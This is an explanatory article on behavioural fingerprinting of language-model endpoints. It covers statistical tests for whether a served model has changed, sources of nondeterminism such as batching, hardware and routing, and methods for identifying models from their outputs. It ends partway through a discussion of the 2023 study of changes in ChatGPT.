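# Behavioural fingerprinting of AI models: testing whether outputs have changed or only vary as usual

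## What is a behavioural fingerprint, and what does a test of it ask?

A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical summary of an AI model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. Testers use it to check whether a model they access over the internet still behaves as it did before. They take one fingerprint as a reference, take another later, and compare the two. Comparing them is difficult because an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same prompt within a minute.

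Such tests are needed because most customers never hold the model itself. They send text to an endpoint, meaning the address at which a provider serves a model and the software and hardware behind it. The provider can retrain the model, move it to other machines, or quantise it (store its weights, the numbers learned in training, at lower precision to save memory and cost) without changing the address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) names three groups who depend on consistency: developers whose applications may break, researchers who want reproducible experiments, and regulators who assessed an earlier version and assume the provider still serves it.

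Users' impressions are a poor substitute for a test because they cannot distinguish a changed model from a run of unlucky answers. In April 2026, Axios reported weeks of complaints that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse (*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*). Anthropic denied making any changes in order to shift computing power to other projects.

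### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has the probability

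$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and only three tokens matter: "blue" with logit 2, "green" with 1 and "red" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, "blue" rises to 87% and "red" drops below 2%. At temperature 2, "blue" falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, unless several tokens tie for first place, in which case they share the probability equally. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so software must handle that setting as a special case. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that many commercial endpoints seem to behave differently at zero than the limit suggests.

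Testers cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* states that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Even a temperature of zero does not remove all variation, because server load and hardware can change the logits.

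In the colour example at temperature 1, two answers from the same unchanged model differ 49% of the time, so a different answer is almost no evidence of a change. The probabilities of the possible outputs stay the same in an unchanged model, so it is useful to define a model's "behaviour" as its probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The number of possible outputs grows rapidly with length. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models as 128,256 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{255}$ different outputs of 50 tokens. Almost all of them have negligible probability, but a tester still cannot write down the full distribution and has to work from samples.

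The tester collects samples by sending probes, which are fixed prompts with fixed settings, many times. A fingerprint summarises the answers, and the tester compares later fingerprints with a reference fingerprint called the baseline. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that makes 800 requests for each fingerprint, each only a few tokens long, and converts every answer into a list of numbers. It takes a new fingerprint every few hours. It needs only black-box access, meaning access to the returned text but not to the weights or token probabilities. A baseline can also come from a source other than the endpoint's earlier outputs. Gao and colleagues ran Meta's published Llama weights on their own machines and used the outputs as the baseline for models that nine companies served under the same names.

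### Three tasks called fingerprinting

Researchers use the word fingerprinting for at least three tasks, and a method that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Leshin and colleagues work on change detection, which means testing whether an endpoint's behaviour has shifted since the baseline. Such a test can raise an alarm without identifying what happened or which model is now answering. Chauvin and colleagues aim to detect "*any* change, however small".

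Identification means working out which known model an application uses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where an attacker begins by finding out which operating system a remote machine runs. Asking the model for its name is unreliable (Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, claimed to be GPT-4), so their tool sends as few as eight chosen queries, and a trained classifier picks among 42 model versions with an accuracy above 95%. They looked for queries whose answers differ as much as possible between versions, but as little as possible within a version when the sampling settings or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) vary. A change detector has to be sensitive to such differences, because an operator who rewrites the system prompt has changed what users get.

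Proving ownership means showing that a suspect model derives from somebody else's. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, cite a case from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model that the French company Mistral later confirmed was its own, leaked by a business partner's employee. People who take a model often alter it, so Xu and colleagues want an ownership fingerprint to survive fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning (removing weights), merging with other models, and changes to how the software picks tokens. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests for this robustness with LeafBench, a benchmark covering 149 model instances and 13 kinds of modification, including quantisation and sampling strategy. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, consider sensitivity to such modifications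 a defect of earlier ownership methods.

A change detector should flag a quantised copy of a model as changed, whereas an ownership test should still match it to the original. The two kinds of test are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. In their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain of terminological confusion in the field. They classify "behavioural fingerprints" under ownership and provenance, while Leshin and colleagues use the phrase for change detection.

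The border is not perfectly sharp, though. Leshin and colleagues also used their fingerprints to identify which provider was serving a given copy of one model, Kimi-K2, by looking for the closest match among candidates. This kind of identification depends on small differences between copies of the same model.

### The null hypothesis and two kinds of error

The null hypothesis is that $P$, the distribution of outputs at the time of the baseline, equals $Q$, the distribution now, so the two sets of samples differ only by chance. In Gao and colleagues' formulation, each possible output must be exactly as probable now as it was at the baseline, for every prompt in the tester's set. If a model had changed only in its answers about medicine, the hypothesis would still hold for a set of prompts about geography. Real changes tend to affect outputs on other topics too. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned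 a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the difference on passages from Wikipedia.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead take as their null hypothesis that the model's weights are unchanged. But a tester who sees only outputs cannot check that directly, and new hardware can shift the outputs without changing the weights. The hypothesis $P = Q$ fits the tester's evidence better. Under it, a new graphics card and a new model both count as changes if they shift the outputs.

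A test can report a change when $P = Q$, which is a false alarm or Type I error, or it can miss a real change, which is a Type II error. The tester chooses the acceptable rate of false alarms in advance. This rate is called the significance level, $\alpha$, and is often 0.05 or 0.01. Power is the probability that the test detects a given real change, and it depends on the change and the number of samples. With the samples and method held fixed, lowering $\alpha$ leads to fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

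The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If it falls below $\alpha$, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the distributions differ. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance that the model is unchanged, because that chance also depends on how often the provider changes its models, which is not part of the calculation.

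### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test reshuffles the data to compute a probability under the null hypothesis, even though $P$ is unknown.

Say a tester sends one probe three times in March and three times in April, and counts the words in each answer. March gives 41, 44 and 47 words, and April gives 52, 55 and 60. The April mean exceeds the March mean by 11.67 words. If nothing has changed, the month is an arbitrary label, and the same six numbers could equally well have fallen into the two months in any other arrangement. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six belong to April. The tester works out the difference for all of them:

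| Answers labelled April | Answers labelled March | April mean minus March mean |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 55, 60 (observed) | 41, 44, 47 | 11.67 |
| 47, 55, 60 | 41, 44, 52 | 8.33 |
| 47, 52, 60 | 41, 44, 55 | 6.33 |
| 44, 55, 60 | 41, 47, 52 | 6.33 |
| ... 15 further splits ... | | |
| 41, 44, 47 | 52, 55, 60 | −11.67 |

Only the observed split reaches 11.67, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the smallest p-value possible with 20 splits, because the observed split is always included in the count. If the April outputs had been 47, 55 and 60 words long and the March outputs 41, 44 and 52, two of the 20 splits would have reached the observed difference, and the p-value would have been 0.10.

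This test was one-sided, which is appropriate if the tester had predicted longer answers in April. Without that prediction, a drop of 11.67 words would have been just as surprising, so the last row of the table also counts and the p-value is 2/20. Fingerprint comparisons are usually two-sided in this way because they measure the distance between two samples, which stays the same when the two groups swap places.

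The smallest possible p-value drops quickly with more data. Four outputs from each period allow 70 splits, five allow 252 and ten allow 184,756. For larger samples, software tries a random selection of shuffles, perhaps a thousand, and reports the fraction whose difference is at least as large as the observed one. If no shuffle produces a difference that large, the fraction is zero, which overstates the evidence. A common correction adds one to both the number of shuffles that do and the total number of shuffles. With several prompts, Leshin and colleagues shuffle the answers to each prompt separately, so that answers to different prompts are never swapped.

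Gao and colleagues also describe an alternative for testers who can sample freely from the reference model. They draw a thousand pairs of fresh samples from it and measure how much two samples from the same model usually differ. The permutation test needs no extra samples, but it may have somewhat less power. It also assumes that the labels are arbitrary under the null hypothesis. If all the March answers came from one overloaded machine, the two months could differ for reasons that shuffling the labels cannot reveal.

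### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

In their paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is strictly below $\alpha$. Under that rule, with $\alpha$ at 0.05, a test that compares three outputs with three others can never reject the null hypothesis. It therefore has zero power against any change, even if a provider swaps in an entirely different model.

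Larger tests can have nearly the same problem, though the cause is less obvious. Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with versions quantised to 8 bits, at a significance level of 0.05. They used 25 prompts, an average of ten samples per prompt and outputs of up to 50 tokens. They also compared each full-precision model with itself to measure false alarms.

| Model | Power to detect 8-bit quantisation | False-alarm rate |
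|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The test detected the quantised Llama-3.1 70B every time. It missed the quantised Llama-3.1 8B in 92% of trials, and it flagged the quantised Gemma-2 9B no more often than the original. Quantisation likely barely changes those two models' outputs on these prompts, in which case many users would not mind the miss. But an outside tester does not know in advance which of these cases applies. When a test fails to reject, either nothing has changed or the change is too small for the test to detect with that many samples, and the p-value does not distinguish between the two. A tester who wants positive evidence that the model is unchanged needs an equivalence test, which requires stating in advance how much difference is tolerable.

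## Why does an unchanged model give different outputs?

Most of the variation in a model's answers comes from the random draw of each token, which Chauvin and colleagues call intentional non-determinism. They use "unintentional non-determinism" for changes in the token probabilities themselves between identical requests.

Anyone who runs the software can fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. The same seed should reproduce the same draws, but servers process many requests together, and with some software a request's draws depend on the requests processed alongside it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, had to replace its standard sampling function for this reason. A temperature of zero avoids the problem because the software then picks the most probable token,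 so any remaining variation must come from the arithmetic.

### Rounding

Computers store most fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a machine kept only three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 would round to 1,010.

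Language models are prone to this because they usually run in 16-bit formats. The common format BF16 keeps between two and three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that BF16 rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1.

The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so rounding can make outputs vary only if something changes the order between one request and the next. Some operations on a graphics processor (GPU) add numbers in the order its many cores finish, which is unpredictable, but a language model generating text typically uses none of them. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) rejects the popular explanation that these operations cause the variation. He multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results down to the last bit.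 *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) likewise describes such operations as uncommon in modern models. Something else must therefore change the order of addition.

### How other people's requests change a token

He's answer is the batch size. A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so servers group them into batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. It can change a token, even at temperature zero, as follows:

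1. The server adds the tester's request to a batch.
2. The GPU runs kernels, small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, which involve very long sums. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. In a batch of four, one core computes $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. In a batch of one, two cores compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If $a$ is 1,000 and the others are 4, three-digit arithmetic gives 1,000 for the large batch and 1,010 for the small one.
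4. These small discrepancies pass through the model's layers and slightly alter the logits.
5. If the top token has a clear lead, the output stays the same. If the top two are almost tied, they can swap places, and the software picks the other one.
6. The model's next prediction depends on the text so far, so the two answers can now go separate ways.

No information leaks from the other requests. They matter only because they alter how the GPU divides up the work.

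Yuan and colleagues recorded a swap of this kind between two runs of one model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. To measure what happens after a swap, Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, then repeated them on a server handling six requests per second. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but rarely for more than a few tokens at a stretch after it.

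Thinking Machines Lab showed how much variety this can produce. It asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

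No single answer made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two of these answers picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. A tester who treated any difference at temperature zero as a sign of a new model would therefore raise a false alarm in most comparisons. But a probe that asked for only the first 100 tokens would have shown no variation in this experiment.

### The remedy and its cost

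Horace He fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after he improved one of the kernels.

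SGLang adopted the approach the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond and colleagues later found that its deterministic mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% when the server processed large sets of requests. The slowdown could be greater when only some requests needed deterministic answers. A server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but if one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slow kernels and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

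Papers from 2026 propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens with its normal kernels, then recompute them in batches of a fixed size and discard any that don't match. In the same test with eleven requests, this gave 911 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues instead pad the batch to a constant size during generation, so the kernels always split the sums the same way. They report 15% to 324% more throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. *God Does Not Play Dice*, from October, makes batch invariance a condition for accepting GPU kernels written by AI models.

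Gond and colleagues suggest that overhead may be why deterministic modes are still used mainly for debugging and verification. A tester should therefore assume that a commercial endpoint's outputs vary with its load unless the provider says otherwise. Even the deterministic mode described by Zhao and colleagues guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software.

### Different hardware and software

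Different types of GPU use different kernels for the same operation, and their circuits round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models at temperature zero on Nvidia A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems got different answers on at least one pair of GPU types. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU differed in 0% to 25% of comparisons.

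They also measured why. Moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap between the top two logits by about 0.063. A swap requires the original gap to be smaller than that, meaning that the top token is less than about 6.5% more probable than the runner-up. Such near-ties are rare, but a long answer has many chances to hit one. If the chance of a swap at each token is $p$, the chance of at least one swap in $L$ tokens is

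$$1-(1-p)^L$$

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply a $p$ of very roughly 0.3%. At that rate, about 1.5% of five-token answers would differ between two types of GPU, as would 59% of 300-token answers and 95% of 1,000-token answers. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Cooper and colleagues' own, more careful version of this calculation typically predicted about one and a half times as much divergence as they observed.

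Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition, or about three of its 30 problems. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't write out long chains of reasoning, accuracy varied by 2 points and length by about 120 tokens. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic eliminated the variation on this competition for both models.

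Software can also change the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so runs before and after midnight used different prompts. This alone could make outputs appear to differ between GPUs on up to 38% of problems. A tester who compares fingerprints taken on different days could likewise mistake a change in the date for a change in the model.

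Hardware also matters at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws. With two competing tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability $p$ of the first by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.063 in a token's log-odds moves a probability of 50% by 1.6 percentage points but a probability of 99% by only 0.06. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in four models on four types of processor, running each configuration 50 times. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably, and more so in larger batches. Such shifts are easy to miss in a test on sampled text because, with 100 answers, chance alone typically moves the observed share of a 50% token by 5 percentage points.

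### Routing between machines

A large service runs on many machines, and the tester doesn't know which one will answer. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Suppose an endpoint has two kinds of machine, A and B, and sends a fraction $w$ of requests to A. The tester then samples from the mixture

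$$P = wP_A + (1-w)P_B$$

An endpoint's output distribution can change when traffic shifts between machines that answer differently, even if each machine works exactly as before. If machine A answers "blue" 60% of the time and machine B 50%, the endpoint answers "blue" 58% of the time when A handles four fifths of the traffic and 52% when A handles one fifth.

In August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 through a commercial service for two weeks and plotted the log probabilities of the possible first tokens. (A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token, and some services return it with the text.) Each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. Deliberate sampling can't have caused this, because the service calculates log probabilities before it draws a token. Batch size and routing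 are both plausible causes, but the plot can't show how much each contributed.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing only the hardware in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They ran three models on Nvidia A6000 and A100 GPUs and compared the outputs using three statistical tests for collections of texts. They repeated each test 500 times at a 5% significance level. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test reported a difference.

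| Model | Rank-based uniformity test | Maximum mean discrepancy | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 6.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models behave equivalently on the two cards, because they count only rates above 50% as a significant deviation. But if the hardware made no difference and the tests worked as designed, every rate should be within a point or two of 5%. The rates of 8% to 14% are too high for that. The cause could be a small hardware effect or tests that raise too many false alarms, and we can't tell which from these figures. At least one test was clearly off, since a hardware effect can't explain why the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test almost never rejected. Comparing one A6000 with another in the same way would show how much of the excess comes from the tests.

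### Which variation counts as normal?

The null hypothesis is $P = Q$, so a test that detects a switch to new hardware has worked correctly. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. This alarm was useful to a researcher who needs exactly reproducible results, but it was a false alarm for a customer who only wanted to know whether Parasail had replaced the model.

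Chauvin and colleagues count every systematic difference as a change, whatever its cause, because any such difference could affect an application or an experiment. Testers can instead collect the baseline over several days, at busy and quiet times, so that it includes the usual mixture of machines and batch sizes. An alarm then means that the endpoint has moved outside its usual range. This broader baseline makes the test less sensitive, because a slightly quantised model may differ less from the original than two of the provider's machines differ from each other.

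A broad baseline can also include faults. In August 2025, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). Misconfigured servers also corrupted some outputs, and a compiler bug disrupted an older model for almost two weeks. Anthropic attributed users' complaints entirely to such infrastructure bugs. A tester who collected a baseline that month could have recorded the faults as normal behaviour and later flagged the repair as a change.

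A narrow baseline can cause false alarms. Leshin and colleagues adopt the latest fingerprint as the new baseline after every alarm. If an endpoint alternates between two kinds of machine, this procedure could raise an alarm at each switch, even though the overall mixture is stable. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint they took of the model Kimi-K2 at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while none did at the endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot. They didn't establish why. They acknowledge that routing and batching can make it hard to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is "always somewhat unstable".

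## How can a set of outputs be summarised in a fingerprint?

Several hundred answers from March and several hundred from April are hard to compare as raw text, so the tester reduces each set to a summary. The choice of summary determines which changes the test can find. If a model used to answer a question with "Yes" and now answers "Yes, certainly!", the share of correct answers stays the same, but the average length and the number of exclamation marks go up.

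| Summary | What the tester stores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of short answers | How often each answer occurred, for each probe | Anything that appears only in longer text, such as layout or reasoning |
| Strings compared position by position | The full sequence of tokens in each answer | Changes in which words occur together |
| Text embeddings | A list of numbers for each answer, computed by a second model | Differences that barely affect those numbers |
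| Style features | Frequencies of words, opening words, headings and bullet points | Changes of content in the same style |
| Score for one behaviour | For example, the share of refusals or an average toxicity rating | All other behaviour, and the scorer's own mistakes |
| Benchmark accuracy | The share of correct answers | New mistakes that cancel out corrected ones |
| Log probabilities | Values for the most probable next tokens | Changes later in the answer, or in the software that draws the tokens |

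For the summary in the second row, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose one model answers "red apple" or "green pear" equally often, and another answers "red pear" or "green apple" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but two random answers agree in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or from different ones. This summary therefore cannot distinguish these models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with ten samples per prompt, their test also had much less power to detect a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers than to detect coarser quantisation.

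An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Leshin and colleagues tested their embedding-based fingerprints on a model that they ran and deliberately altered. When they changed the model's family, its version, the software that ran it or its numerical precision, the first fingerprint after the change raised an alarm. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the alarm took 18 hourly fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. The delay may be due to the small size of the temperature change rather than to the embedding, because such a change hardly alters the answers. For example, if two tokens' logits differ by 1, the likelier token's share of their combined probability rises from 81% to 84%.

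Log probabilities give more information per request than a sampled answer, because they show how likely several candidate tokens were, not just which one the software drew. But many services don't return them, and if a service calculates them before the draw, they would stay the same even if a fault later corrupted the sampling. Some related summaries need the model's weights. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing where a model came from, reads the top-ranked tokens at several of the model's internal layers. By default it keeps 20 tokens per probe and ignores their order, so a change that only reordered those 20 wouldn't alter the fingerprint.

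### Coarse and fine summaries

A very coarse summary misses some differences between models, no matter how many samples the tester collects. If the tester records only whether each answer is correct, two models with equal accuracy look the same even if they write very differently.

Other summaries can in principle detect every difference between two distributions. The simplest, which Gao and colleagues call the one-hot kernel, records whether two answers are identical. If identical answers are more common within each sample than between them, the distributions differ. This works for any change given enough data, but long answers can require a huge amount. Suppose a probe has a million equally likely answers. Ten baseline answers and ten new ones form 100 pairs, with an expected 0.0001 identical pairs, so the tester will almost certainly find no matches, whether or not the model has changed.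 To expect even one match from an unchanged model, the tester would need 1,000 answers from each period.

Gao and colleagues give credit for partial matches, which allows far smaller samples but misses a few kinds of difference. The other option is to ask for shorter answers. If a probe has only ten equally likely answers, the same 100 pairs contain ten matches on average. A table of counts then describes the whole distribution of answers to that probe, but not the model's behaviour beyond it.

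### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) takes this approach close to its limit. Language models asked to choose at random tend to favour particular answers, and these differ from model to model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner used ten tasks: pick a random number from 1 to 10, a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite number, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, and a favourite colour, and flip a coin. He put each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 probes. In July 2026 he sent them to 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. He sent each probe to each model 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times if the model was expensive, and three more times at temperature zero.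 He used a system prompt to require one-word answers and switched off any optional reasoning. The collection cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

Before counting, his software removed punctuation and capital letters and converted Arabic and Chinese numerals, so that different spellings of 42 counted as one answer. The fingerprint is the resulting set of 40 distributions. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each probe:

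$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here $H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 100 equally likely numbers has 6.64 bits. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model answers "heads" 80% of the time and another 50%, the divergence is about 0.07. Bruckner averages the divergence over all probes for which both models gave at least ten valid answers.

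The typical distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between answers from different models. The distance between the two halves isn't zero because small samples differ by chance.

The decision rule comes from biometrics, where a scanner compares a fingertip with a stored print. The tester chooses a threshold $\tau$ and accepts an endpoint's claim to serve a given model if the average distance is at most $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ means accepting more impostors but rejecting fewer genuine models. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where these two kinds of mistake are equally common.

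| Probes used | Approximate requests | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

That is cheap, but an error rate of 7.3% means rejecting about one honest endpoint in 14. The test conditions were also easy, because Bruckner assigned each model's repeated answers alternately to two halves, so both halves came from the same period and much the same mixture of machines. For 31 models, he also compared two or more providers serving the same model, and the typical distance rose to 0.227. A genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair in 88% of these comparisons, down from 97% in the split-half test. A threshold set using split halves would therefore reject too many honest endpoints on another day or at another provider.

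The impostors in this experiment were always other models in the catalogue, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the method would detect a quantised copy of the right model, a harder and probably more common case.

Ten of the 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of distinct models. This doesn't support Bruckner's claim that these endpoints differ more than two distinct models typically do, because 95% of pairs of distinct models lie beyond that threshold. A few cases were extreme, though, such as Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, where the distance of 0.716 was well above the typical figure for different models. Bruckner stresses that a deviation can have innocent causes, such as updated weights or quantisation that the developer approved.

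Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, object that a distance threshold gives no p-value for an individual audit. Their method also counts answers to multiple-choice questions, but then applies a significance test.

The fingerprints also carry some information about ancestry. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But heavy further training can evidently overwrite inherited patterns, since Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super, which derives from Llama, was closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama.

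Bruckner left out models whose reasoning users cannot switch off. He didn't want to mix answers that follow hidden reasoning with immediate ones, since they come from different processes. A tester would need separate baselines and many more tokens per request for such models.

### Style, and summaries built for identification

Longer answers contain stylistic habits that are easy to measure. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model from a single answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

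To find out what gave the models away, they removed information from the texts and trained the classifier again.

| What remained of each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| A summary written by another model | 58.1% |
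| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the information that identifies a model is in its word choice. GPT-4o used "certainly" and "such as" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often. Even the first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

These features work much less well for the smaller differences that matter in change detection. Accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% by chance, when the classifier had to tell apart four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. When Sun and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only how the software picked tokens, the classifier could barely tell the settings apart. Its highest accuracy for any two settings was 59.6%, against 50% by chance.

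However, those figures are for single answers. A classifier that guesses, with a 50% chance of being right on each text, will rarely exceed 53% accuracy over 1,000 texts, so an accuracy of 59.6% would be strong evidence of a difference. A feature that barely helps to identify the source of one answer can therefore still reveal a change across a large sample. The comparisons with accuracies between 50% and 52% would need far more texts, if they contain any signal.

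Pasquini and colleagues choose both the questions and the features of the answers to help identify models. Some of the most useful questions ask the model about itself, such as "What's the size of your training set?" The answers are often false, but each version tends to give its own false answer. Questions that separate few models on their own can still help in combination, because they cover cases that the others miss. One variant of their tool, LLMmap, turns the eight answers into a single list of numbers. Testers can store this list and later compare unknown models with it, including models that were not in the training data.

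*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used these lists of numbers for a different task, matching 22 modified models with the parent models they were derived from. The correct parent ranked first in only five cases and in the top three in 11. This is compatible with the accuracy of over 95% that Pasquini and colleagues reported for naming known versions, because training that separates different versions doesn't particularly tend to keep a modified model close to its parent.

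### How a summary can create a finding

A set of outputs can be summarised by measures such as accuracy and average length. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the best-known study of changes in a commercial model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used such measures to compare the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with the instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also set 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode and submitted the raw answers to its automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the answers from the March version of GPT-4 and 10% from the June version.

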